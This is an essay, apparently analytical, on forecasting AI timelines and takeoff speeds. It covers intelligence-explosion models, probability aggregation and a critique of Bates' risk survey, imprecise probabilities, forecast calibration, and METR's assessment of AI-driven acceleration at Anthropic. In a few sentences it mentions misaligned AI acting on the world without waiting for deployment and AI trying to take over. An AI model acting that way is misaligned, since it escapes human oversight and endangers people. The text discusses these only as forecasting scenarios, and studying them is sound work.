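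Kokotajlo and Lifland instead estimated how long each step would take human researchers alone, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. They thought people would need 19 years, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years, to get from a superhuman AI researcher to AI vastly better than any human researcher. They expected AI to speed up progress 25-fold at the start of that step and 250-fold by the end. Dividing by 79, the geometric mean of those factors, shortens 19 years to about three months and 380 years to about five years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the speed-up factors, which they based on their own reasoning and on surveys of AI researchers. For the earlier step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, an average of four forecasts from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was slower than theirs. Its median was about seven months, compared with their four,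 and its 90th percentile was about 25 months, compared with their 11.

By December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had become less confident of an explosion. In their April forecast, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The AI Futures Model, with Lifland's parameters, gave a median ratio of 1.2 when only research taste improved. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they did so at least as sharply as in the April forecast. These are doublings of research speed, so the ratios can't be converted directly into values of g. The new model also let computing power grow, which made extremely slow takeoffs less likely. Its distribution was less divided between explosion and stagnation than the old one.

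In Lifland's results from the model, the chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence was 26% within a year and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure much more because the model leaves out hardware automation, which would take time to have an effect. Hardware automation could restart a takeoff in which software progress had stalled, but it would do less to shorten one that was already fast.

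In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated improvements in software after AI had fully automated AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that these improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years of progress into the same time. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Davidson agreed that their range for the ultimate limits of software was too narrow, and that a wider one would give more probability to dramatic explosions. Widening this range mostly lengthens the fast tail, because a higher limit leaves more room for a feedback loop that is already accelerating but makes little difference to one that fizzles out long before reaching it.

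All these forecasts are about what AI could do, but its effects on the world may follow a different schedule. In 2023 Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of economic tasks and AI that could do all of them. If the AI was aligned, he expected businesses and governments to take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%. Misaligned AI might affect the world suddenly if it acted without waiting for people to deploy it.

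### Why early arrival and fast takeoff go together

The probability of an early arrival followed by a fast takeoff depends on how arrival date and takeoff speed are related, so a forecaster can't calculate it from a separate distribution for each. There are good reasons to expect the two to be correlated.

Early arrival of advanced AI would suggest a faster takeoff, partly because if AI is easy to improve, progress will be faster both before and after it automates research. Davidson's 2023 framework gives one estimate of this effect. His median assumption was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ computing operations with 2020 algorithms. Lowering that to 10³¹, which would also bring arrival forward, raised his chance of an economy-wide takeoff in under a year from 25% to 40%, and in under three years from 50% to 70%. If AI arrives late, takeoff may also be slower because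 companies may have already used up easy sources of growth, such as devoting a larger share of the world's chips to AI.

Another reason is that developers can apply a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip needs factories. If the software loop is strong, it will probably take off soon after AI automates research, before AI has automated chip production. If that loop is weak, superintelligence may depend on the slower hardware loops, so takeoff would finish later and take longer.

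The AI Futures Model also shows a correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, 35% had doublings that sped up at least as sharply as in the April 2025 forecast, compared with 17% of all simulations. The correlation is partly an assumption, because the modellers linked the parameters for coding and research taste, but it is a reason to be careful with forecasts that assume a particular arrival date. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that most obstacles to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would also have prevented a superhuman coder that year. Their median of 13 months assumes that AI arrives early, and would be too fast as a forecast across all arrival dates.

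Kokotajlo himself isn't sure that late takeoffs would be slower. If AI automates research only in the 2040s, companies may by then have far more computing power, and the first methods to succeed may be very wasteful, leaving plenty of room for quick improvements. Takeoff might then be extremely fast. Its speed depends on why AI was late. If one idea was missing, chips would have piled up in the meantime, but if every improvement was hard to find, that difficulty would probably continue into takeoff.

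A joint table gives a probability for each combination of timeline and takeoff speed. The table below has one row for Automated Coder arriving before the forecaster's median date and one for it arriving after, so each row must add up to 50%. The column totals are Lifland's December 2025 figures for takeoff. The numbers in the cells are invented to show a moderate correlation.

| Automated Coder arrives | Takeoff under 1 year | Takeoff of 1 to 3 years | Takeoff over 3 years | Total |
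|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the median date | 22% | 15% | 13% | 50% |
| After the median date | 8% | 15% | 27% | 50% |
| Total | 30% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

Treating arrival and takeoff as independent would make both rows 15%, 15% and 20%. The chance of an early arrival with a fast takeoff, the combination that leaves people the least time to prepare, would then be 15% instead of 22%. The chance of a late arrival with a fast takeoff would be almost twice what it should be.

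Assuming independence also leads to wrong forecasts once the arrival date becomes clearer. The chance of a takeoff within a year should rise from 30% to 44% if Automated Coder arrives before the median date, and fall to 16% if the median date passes without it. A forecaster who assumed independence would stay at 30% in both cases. She might also rely too heavily on having several years between an early Automated Coder and superintelligence, giving this a 40% chance instead of the table's 26%.

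The table can also include Kokotajlo's doubt. If the forecaster gives a 25% chance that the relationship runs the other way, the two rows are swapped in that case. Weighting the two versions of the table by their probabilities gives an 18.5% chance of an early arrival with a fast takeoff, and the chance of a fast takeoff after an early arrival falls from 44% to 37%. Her uncertainty about the direction weakens the correlation, but the rows would become identical only if she thought both directions equally likely.

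The same evidence can change forecasts of both timelines and takeoff speed. After METR found in November 2026 that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Davidson argued that many people had shortened their timelines without noticing that the finding also made an explosion more likely. He divided the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. He thought the evidence showed that the first link was much stronger than he had believed, and the other two slightly stronger. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should conclude instead that research effort yields more progress than expected, unless companies also sharply increased hiring or computing power for experiments.

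### Could self-improvement flatten out?

Toby Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is credible but probably won't happen. In July 2026 he described AI self-improvement as a gradual process in which thousands of researchers first hand over coding and simple experiments to AI. Coding may not be what holds research back. Researchers also choose which experiments to run, notice conceptual problems and invent new architectures, and Ord thought AI had not yet shown that it could do these things.

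Ord's argument doesn't depend on AI lacking those skills, however. Nearly everyone expects progress to level off eventually, as AI approaches physical limits or becomes too complex to improve easily. Ord asks whether progress will accelerate before that, or only slow down. In the feedback model, both sides expect g to be negative in the end, but he doubts that it will be positive at the beginning. Even if AI automated every research job, progress might not accelerate, since new ideas could become harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows.

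But takeoff can be fast even if Ord is right about g. Suppose that before automation, software efficiency doubles every six months, so ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take five years. AI then takes over the research and completes the first doubling in six weeks. If g is −0.05, ten doublings take about a year and a half. Even at −0.2, where progress slows markedly, they take two and a half years. They would still take five years only if each doubling took nearly 30% longer than the last. Davidson argues more generally that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if progress didn't keep accelerating.

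This reply depends on the initial fourfold speed-up, and Ord's point about research skills matters most there. If AI writes code very quickly but people still have to choose the experiments, the first doubling might take four or five months instead of six weeks. METR's finding counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour hardly helps without faster growth in computing power. It doesn't test Davidson's more moderate view, that experiments become a bottleneck only after a large speed-up. Davidson therefore thought an explosion still might or might not happen. Lifland and colleagues were more confident that month, and all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down.

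A plateau in software might also be temporary. Davidson and colleagues argue that loops involving chip technology and chip production could still produce an explosion after the software loop stalls. Those loops need factories and equipment, so people would probably have more warning, and the growth would be spread over more companies and countries.

Ord warns that even if progress later flattens, a burst that packed five years of advances into one could skip the smaller accidents from which people usually learn to make a technology safe. But he expects a further delay before even a superintelligent system could do every job well. He compares such a system to a brilliant new graduate, who lacks the experience and relationships needed to run a large company. He guesses that gaining them could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. A forecaster who accepts that estimate should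 add the delay when predicting effects on the economy, but not when predicting how soon AI will be able to do AI research, because it can practise that inside the company that built it.

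## When the probabilities themselves are uncertain

A forecaster who gives AI a 20% chance of reaching some milestone within five years is uncertain about the date. She may also be uncertain about the 20%, and feel that 10% or 30% would have been just as reasonable. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, describes this as uncertainty about a definitive number, which she would adopt as her probability if she knew it. For a bent coin, this number would be the share of heads in a very long run of tosses.

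Suppose a decision-maker thinks the definitive number is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. If she has to act now, she should use the mean, 20%. Howard shows that logical consistency requires the mean, not the median, as others had suggested. Her doubt about the 20% matters only if the same unknown number applies to several events, or if she can learn more before acting.

Howard uses nuclear power plants to illustrate the case of several events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two plants has a 10% chance of failing. If the 10% is firm, a failure at one plant doesn't change the other plant's chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%. If instead the plants share a design that is equally likely to carry no risk or a 20% risk for each plant, the chance that both fail is 2%, and a failure at one raises the other's chance from 10% to 20%.

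### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates (2022) argued that this kind of uncertainty makes the risk from AI much lower than most experts think. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize from Open Philanthropy (*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, including 14 who called themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents assumed that someone builds AGI and gave a probability for each of six steps adapted from Joe Carlsmith's premises, ending with an existential catastrophe caused by AI that nobody controls. The average answers for the six steps multiply to 18.7%, fairly close to the 23.2% that respondents gave when Bates asked about the whole chain directly. For the self-described experts, the two figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

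Bates then ran a simulation, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had devised to study why we see no sign of aliens. In each of 5,000 runs, the program picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers to get one possible level of risk. The risk was below 3% in about 51% of the runs, so Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where it is that low. The headline estimate, an average across all the runs, was 1.6%.

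The runs cluster at low values because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of the six is 10% instead, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% increases it only to 1.3%.

### Mean risk and typical risk

The 1.6% can't be the probability of catastrophe, even on the essay's own figures. Bates reports a risk of 50% or more in around 5% of the runs, and those runs alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability.

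The headline figure is so low because Bates averaged the runs by the geometric mean of odds. This means converting each of the n probabilities p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 runs is 9.65%, six times the headline figure.

One reader of the essay used a game to show how the geometric mean of odds can lead to a bad decision. A player tosses a fair coin and a second coin that is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads, and wins if both land heads. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The mean of these two probabilities is 25%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 9%. Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. At 25% the game is worth $5 on average, while at 9% it would lose $11. Someone who played many times, with the second coin's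 bias chosen again at random each time, would win about a quarter of the games, so refusing to play would be a mistake.

The geometric mean of odds is useful for combining several people's forecasts of one event. Another reader knew of two large tests in which it had done better than the ordinary mean or the median. Bates preferred it for this reason, but conceded that the ordinary mean was defensible and that the spread of results mattered more than any average. But the essay can't treat the simulated figures both as opinions about a single risk and as worlds we might live in. The share of figures below 3% is the chance of living in a low-risk world only if the figures represent possible worlds, and in that case the law of total probability requires the ordinary mean.

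The method worked better for aliens because the question there was how likely it is that no other civilisations exist, and the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to that. If a coin toss decides whether there are ten billion civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but there is still a 50% chance that there are none. With AI risk, the simulated quantity is already a probability, and its mean is the chance of catastrophe.

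### Steps that rise and fall together

The simulation also treats the steps as unrelated, so it can combine a pessimist's answer for one step with an optimist's for the next. This assumption can change the result a lot. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 99%.

If the three are independent, there are eight equally likely worlds. In one of them, every step has a probability of 99%, and the risk is 97%. In the other seven, at least one step has a probability of 1%, so the risk is below 1%. The mean risk over all eight is 12.5%, nearly all of it from the one dangerous world.

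If a single cause, such as how hard it is to make AI safe, determines all three probabilities, the risk is either 97% or 0.0001%.

| The three step probabilities | Share of worlds with risk below 1% | Mean risk | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7 in 8 | 12.5% | 0.15% |
| Always equal | 1 in 2 | 48.5% | 0.57% |

Each step's probability averages 50% in both rows, but the mean risk nearly quadruples when the steps' probabilities rise and fall together. The geometric mean of odds stays below 1% even where the chance of catastrophe is about 50%.

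Bates acknowledged that correlated steps were a serious weakness of the method, but found only modest correlations in the survey. Even so, they raised the ordinary mean from 9.65% to 17.3% when Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers and averaged the products. That is close to the 15% that was already the central estimate of the Future Fund, the grant-maker whose contest had prompted the essay. The geometric mean of odds rose less, from 1.6% to 2.3%. It was also more sensitive to extreme answers, and dropping the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step raised it to about 7%.

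Keeping each person's answers together may also be wrong. A respondent may be pessimistic about every step out of temperament, which would make the answers more correlated than the steps are. The true figure could lie between the two means, or above both if the respondents underestimated how much the steps have in common.

### When research can show which world we are in

Even when the spread of possible probabilities doesn't change which option is best today, it can greatly affect whether to decide today or wait. In the version of the example with independent steps, suppose a catastrophe would cause 100 units of damage and a safeguard costing 10 units would certainly prevent it.

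| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Never buy the safeguard | 12.5 |
| Buy it now | 10 |
| Find out which world is real, then buy only in the dangerous one | 1.6 |

Without research, buying is right. Someone who looked at the typical world, where the risk is below 1%, would decline and lose 2.5 units on average compared with buying. Research lowers the average cost by 8.4 units, so it would be worth paying up to that much for it. If the risk were 12.5% in every world, research would be worthless because there would be nothing to find out. Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would save 8.75 units, slightly more than learning the risk. This fits Howard's result that learning the outcome is worth at least as much as learning its probability.

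A higher mean risk doesn't always make research more valuable. If the three steps move together, the mean risk is 48.5%, but research saves only 5 units, because the safeguard would be needed anyway in half the worlds.

SIPTA's *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022), from a summer school on imprecise probability, gives the general theorem that it is strictly better to wait for free evidence if it might change a decision. With AI, waiting may be risky, since the danger could arrive before the research is finished. In the example, waiting still beats buying now unless there is more than a 77% chance that, in the dangerous world, the answer would come too late. The more destructive the catastrophe, the weaker the case for waiting.

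The essay's argument is stronger here than for its headline claim. Bates recommended that funders spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and suggested studying whether alignment is easy and whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. But the survey can't show how much such research would reveal. One reader imagined two respondents who both answer 50%. The first thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, which no research could predict. The second thinks alignment is either very easy or very hard, and that researchers could find out which. Only the second has a reason to fund research, but the survey data can't distinguish between them.

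### Sets of probabilities

Some philosophers doubt that a forecaster with so little evidence should give a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the main alternative, which represents her beliefs as a set of probability distributions. It compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion.

The standard motivation for using a set of probabilities is a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and also on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue can justify both preferences, because the first requires blue to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. A set of probabilities for blue ranging from zero to two thirds can explain both,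 if people dislike bets with unknown odds.

A set of probabilities needs a decision rule, since different probabilities in the set may favor different actions. Suppose a forecaster will say only that the risk of catastrophe is between 1% and 40%. The full safeguard still costs 10. She could also spend 6 on a half-measure that cuts the damage from 100 to 50. Her expected cost is then 10 with the full safeguard, between 6.5 and 26 with the half-measure, and between 1 and 40 if she does nothing. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules, including the first three in this table.

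| Rule | What it permits | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Any option that no single alternative beats under every probability in the set | All three options |
| E-admissibility | Any option that is best under at least one probability in the set | Full safeguard or nothing |
| Maximin | The option with the best worst case | Full safeguard |
| Maximax | The option with the best best case | Nothing |

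*What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* calls maximality a natural generalisation of maximising expected value. However, it often fails to rank the options. It permits her to do nothing, even though she accepts that the risk could be 40%, and would require her to buy the full safeguard only if the price fell below 1. If she were merely indifferent between buying and not buying, any discount would make buying the better option, but under maximality, cutting the price from 10 to 9 would still not require her to buy.

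Defenders reply that it is sometimes more honest to leave options unranked. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that requiring a preference between every two options fails to respect the evidence. He may be right about belief, but a government still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard, and maximality leaves that choice to habit or politics. Bradley defends sets of probabilities in his thesis on scientific uncertainty, but his conclusions about making decisions with them are largely negative.

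Rules that always pick an option need a further assumption. The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst cases, and the weight on the worst case is called the pessimism index. With an index of one half, the forecaster compares the options as if the risk were 20.5%, and buys the full safeguard. With an index below about 0.23, she does nothing. For this choice, setting the index amounts to choosing a single probability between 1% and 40%, which she had said she couldn't do.

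Forecasters can also express such doubt while keeping a single number. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) discusses the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's charge that simply taking the expected value is naive when evidence is this thin. Lewis develops an alternative, which is to keep one probability but treat it as fragile, meaning that further evidence or reflection could easily change it. The forecaster with a 20% estimate would then act on 20% for now and look harder for evidence. This seems the better approach for most decisions about AI because it still ranks the options, and the earlier example shows how to work out the value of further evidence.

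### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) recommends two further measures. "P(doom)" is the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI apocalypse. Lohn thinks that a single figure for it mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance is the larger part.

His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The claim is that a roll will land on a star. Belief, the strength of the evidence for the claim, is 1/6 because one side is known to have a star. Plausibility, one minus the strength of the evidence against the claim, is 4/6 because two sides are known to be blank. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance. Asked for a probability, the person might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides already seen.

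For AI, Lohn suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He calculates the probability by dividing the first by the sum of the first two. The plausibility of catastrophe is one minus the certainty that it won't happen. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which makes the plausibility 25% too. But 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 also give a probability of 25%, with a plausibility of 99.7%. A policymaker would want to know which the expert meant, because there is much left to learn only in the second case.

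The method has its own difficulties when experts disagree. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe, and shows that their combined belief depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent evidence against catastrophe, the experts contradict each other in 29% of the combined total. Dempster's rule discards that 29% and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

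| What the remaining 85% and 80% represent | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that belief and plausibility may be harder to estimate accurately than probability, which analysts have had more practice estimating.

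The brief doesn't give a rule for turning the numbers into a decision. Strat (2013), in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*, points out that when information is insufficient, no theory can prescribe an action without an added assumption. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews candidate rules, many of which extend rules for choosing without any probabilities. In his example, an investor compares four stocks under three economic scenarios. Five rules that don't use probabilities rank the stocks in five different ways, and each stock comes first under at least one of them.

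Ignorance makes the choice of decision rule more important. Suppose 0.001 of the probability is assigned to catastrophe, 0.003 to no catastrophe, and 0.996 to neither. Maximin treats catastrophe as 99.7% likely, which would justify spending almost any amount to prevent it. Maximax treats it as 0.1% likely, which would justify spending almost nothing. Splitting the unassigned probability equally between the two outcomes gives 49.9%, about double Lohn's 25%. The result of equal splitting also depends on how the cases are listed. Denœux shows that an investor who weights every scenario equally would choose a different stock if one economic scenario were split into two, one with life on Mars and one without.

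Belief and plausibility are therefore most useful for finding out what an expert's probability estimate is based on. Lohn's two extra questions, about the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe, are worth asking even if the final decision uses an ordinary probability.

### Disagreeing about evidence or about hedging

Two people can also agree about the evidence and still give different probabilities. Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, traces many failed conversations about AI risk to this. Some people report what their own model of the world implies, while others first adjust for Knightian uncertainty, by which Ngo means flaws or gaps in a model that they can't account for directly. When someone who doesn't adjust announces a 90% risk, a listener who does adjust hears a claim to predict the future with incredible precision, and they argue about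 that instead of about AI.

Ngo advises making claims that hold up however much the listener hedges. For example, a speaker could say that she sees very few plausible paths to survival. The listener can examine that claim whether he would translate it into 10%, 50% or 90%. If she gives a number, she should say how much hedging it includes. For explicit figures, Ngo suggests giving separate shares for true, false and Knightian uncertainty, much like Lohn's three numbers.

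Doubting a model doesn't always lower a risk estimate by much. Suppose a model implies a 90% risk, and a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the model is badly wrong. Her estimate falls to 50% if she would otherwise have said 10%, but only to 85% if she would otherwise have said 80%. A reader of Ngo's post pointed out that doubt about a pessimistic model is reassuring only if there is some independent reason for optimism.

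Ngo thinks how much people hedge often has little effect on what they should do, because the best strategy is usually the one their actual models support. He makes an exception for people with very strong Knightian uncertainty, who should put more effort into preparing for the unexpected. The decision also depends on how much a safeguard costs. If a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a safeguard that would prevent it costs 10, someone who puts the risk at 50% and someone who puts it at 90% should both buy it, so they don't need to settle how much to hedge. If the safeguard costs 70, only the person at 90% should buy it.

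## How wide the distribution should be

How wide a forecast should be depends on how much informed people disagree and on how often similar forecasts have been wrong. Toby Ord's case for wide timelines in *Broad Timelines* relies mostly on disagreement. The record of AI forecasts partly supports him, but many recent errors were predictions of slower progress than occurred, and widening a forecast is a poor way to correct those.

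### Ord's two arguments

Ord's first argument for a wide distribution is that people who know AI well continue to disagree. Someone who sides with one of them needs a reason to think the others are mistaken. His second argument is that these people are themselves unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% interval in early 2026 extended past 2050, so a reader who took 2030 from him as a firm date was more confident than he was.

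Differences between milestones make the disagreement look larger than it is. Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses" is a claim about ability, while Ege Erdil's 2045 forecast was for the full automation of remote work. The podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) compares Erdil and Kokotajlo on a single event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave it about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, and the average of their probabilities is at least 35%.

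A second problem is that some experts may not have absorbed the latest evidence. A forecast from early 2026 deserves less weight now than one from the same person in November. But a forecaster can't dismiss everyone who disagrees with her as out of date. Erdil spoke to Patel three weeks after METR published the most important new evidence of the year, and he still gave 20%. Ord's argument depends on disagreement that persists after experts have considered the same evidence.

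His second argument has weakened, at least for the nearest milestones. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for Automated Coder was little more than three years wide. Anyone who adopts an expert's uncertainty needs to use the expert's latest forecast and check whether experts' past intervals have been wide enough.

### Errors of centre and errors of width

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion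 by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but his forecast for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, was also far too low. He predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

These forecasts were centred in the wrong place, and widening them would have been a poor remedy, as Todd's FrontierMath forecast shows. Suppose he had kept his median of 32% and widened his 80% interval evenly on the log-odds scale, which keeps percentages between 0 and 100. To include 94%, the interval would have had to run from about 1% to 94%, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

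A forecast's range can be too narrow even when its middle is about right, so that too many outcomes fall outside it. Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher, found in 2025 that people who had made AI forecasts on his website tended to make this mistake.

The log score can separate the two errors. It is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that a forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. Suppose she describes the logarithm of a waiting time by a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Outcomes have a true standard deviation of s, and her centre is off by b. Leaving out a constant, her average score is

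−ln σ − (s² + b²) / (2σ²)

The best width is therefore σ = √(s² + b²). If her centre is off by one true standard deviation, and she doesn't know in which direction, she should make her distribution 41% wider. If she learns the direction, she should move the centre and keep the original width, which gains her a further 0.35 points on average.

With the centre right, the formula also gives the cost of choosing the wrong width.

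| Stated width, compared with the correct one | Average loss in log score |
|---|---|
| One third | 2.90 |
| Half | 0.81 |
| Double | 0.32 |
| Triple | 0.65 |

When a normal distribution is graded with the logarithmic scoring rule, halving its correct width lowers the expected score about two and a half times as much as doubling it. A forecaster who doesn't know how accurate she is should therefore lean towards a distribution that is too wide.

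The direction of past errors is not always clear enough to justify moving the centre of a distribution. Todd's superforecasters underestimated progress, but the scenario *AI 2027* overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

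Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he moved his forecast towards later dates because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. He now thought most paths to full automation of AI research before 2028 would need a breakthrough that broke the trend. He had expected that, when software work was cheap and easy to check, AI could handle tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the gap turned out to be around twentyfold, and that well over a hundredfold was plausible.

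Many forecasts that miss in the same direction may share a single cause. Revenue, benchmark scores and the length of software tasks AI can complete all depend on how fast AI is improving, so one wrong belief about that pace can make all these forecasts wrong. Todd's results are good evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace in 2025 and 2026, but weaker evidence that they will underestimate it again.

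### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, moved many of these forecasts. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing around fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

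The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI scores | 1.9 times |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

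The 95% interval doesn't include uncertainty about which analysis to use. A different analysis can lower the estimate to 1.1, which is barely an acceleration. METR gave two possible reasons why its estimate was lower with every developer included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Part of the acceleration shows up only in the company's internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a survey of the reaction, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and it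 interpolates between releases as one check.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but was very uncertain about this. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

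Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

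One reason to trust METR's judgement is that, according to Mowshowitz, its staff had not expected much acceleration. Mowshowitz thought they should have, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier.

### Cotra's reading

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed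 the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra argues that doubling the overall rate of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Under her rule that the rate of software progress scales with the square root of labour, that takes a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, her rough estimate for today is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

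Cotra assumes that software progress rises with the square root of labour, and the result is sensitive to that exponent. Under her assumption, labour has to speed up about sixfold to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.7 it has to speed up 3.7 times, and with 0.3, 21 times. A reader who finds tenfold hard to believe because AI still can't do the most important work alone could conclude that research depends more on labour than Cotra assumes, or that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

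In April 2026, before such a number appeared, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe that AI was already as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. He thought this very unlikely at the time.

Cotra extrapolates that if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence could arrive within a year. She presents this as a naive calculation. It depends on the feedback loop continuing to speed up, which METR's data can't establish.

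### The November revisions

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which roughly corresponds to attributing 80% of the extra pace to AI. That was about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even under Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of their model-based ones.

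The model had been weak on this point. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the December 2025 version gave later dates than its predecessor largely because AI Futures Project expected less speed-up from AI before full coding automation. In August 2026, the group reported that better modelling and evidence had left its forecasters "somewhat more confident".

The forecasters tried several methods, and they all now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down.

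| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent pace of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
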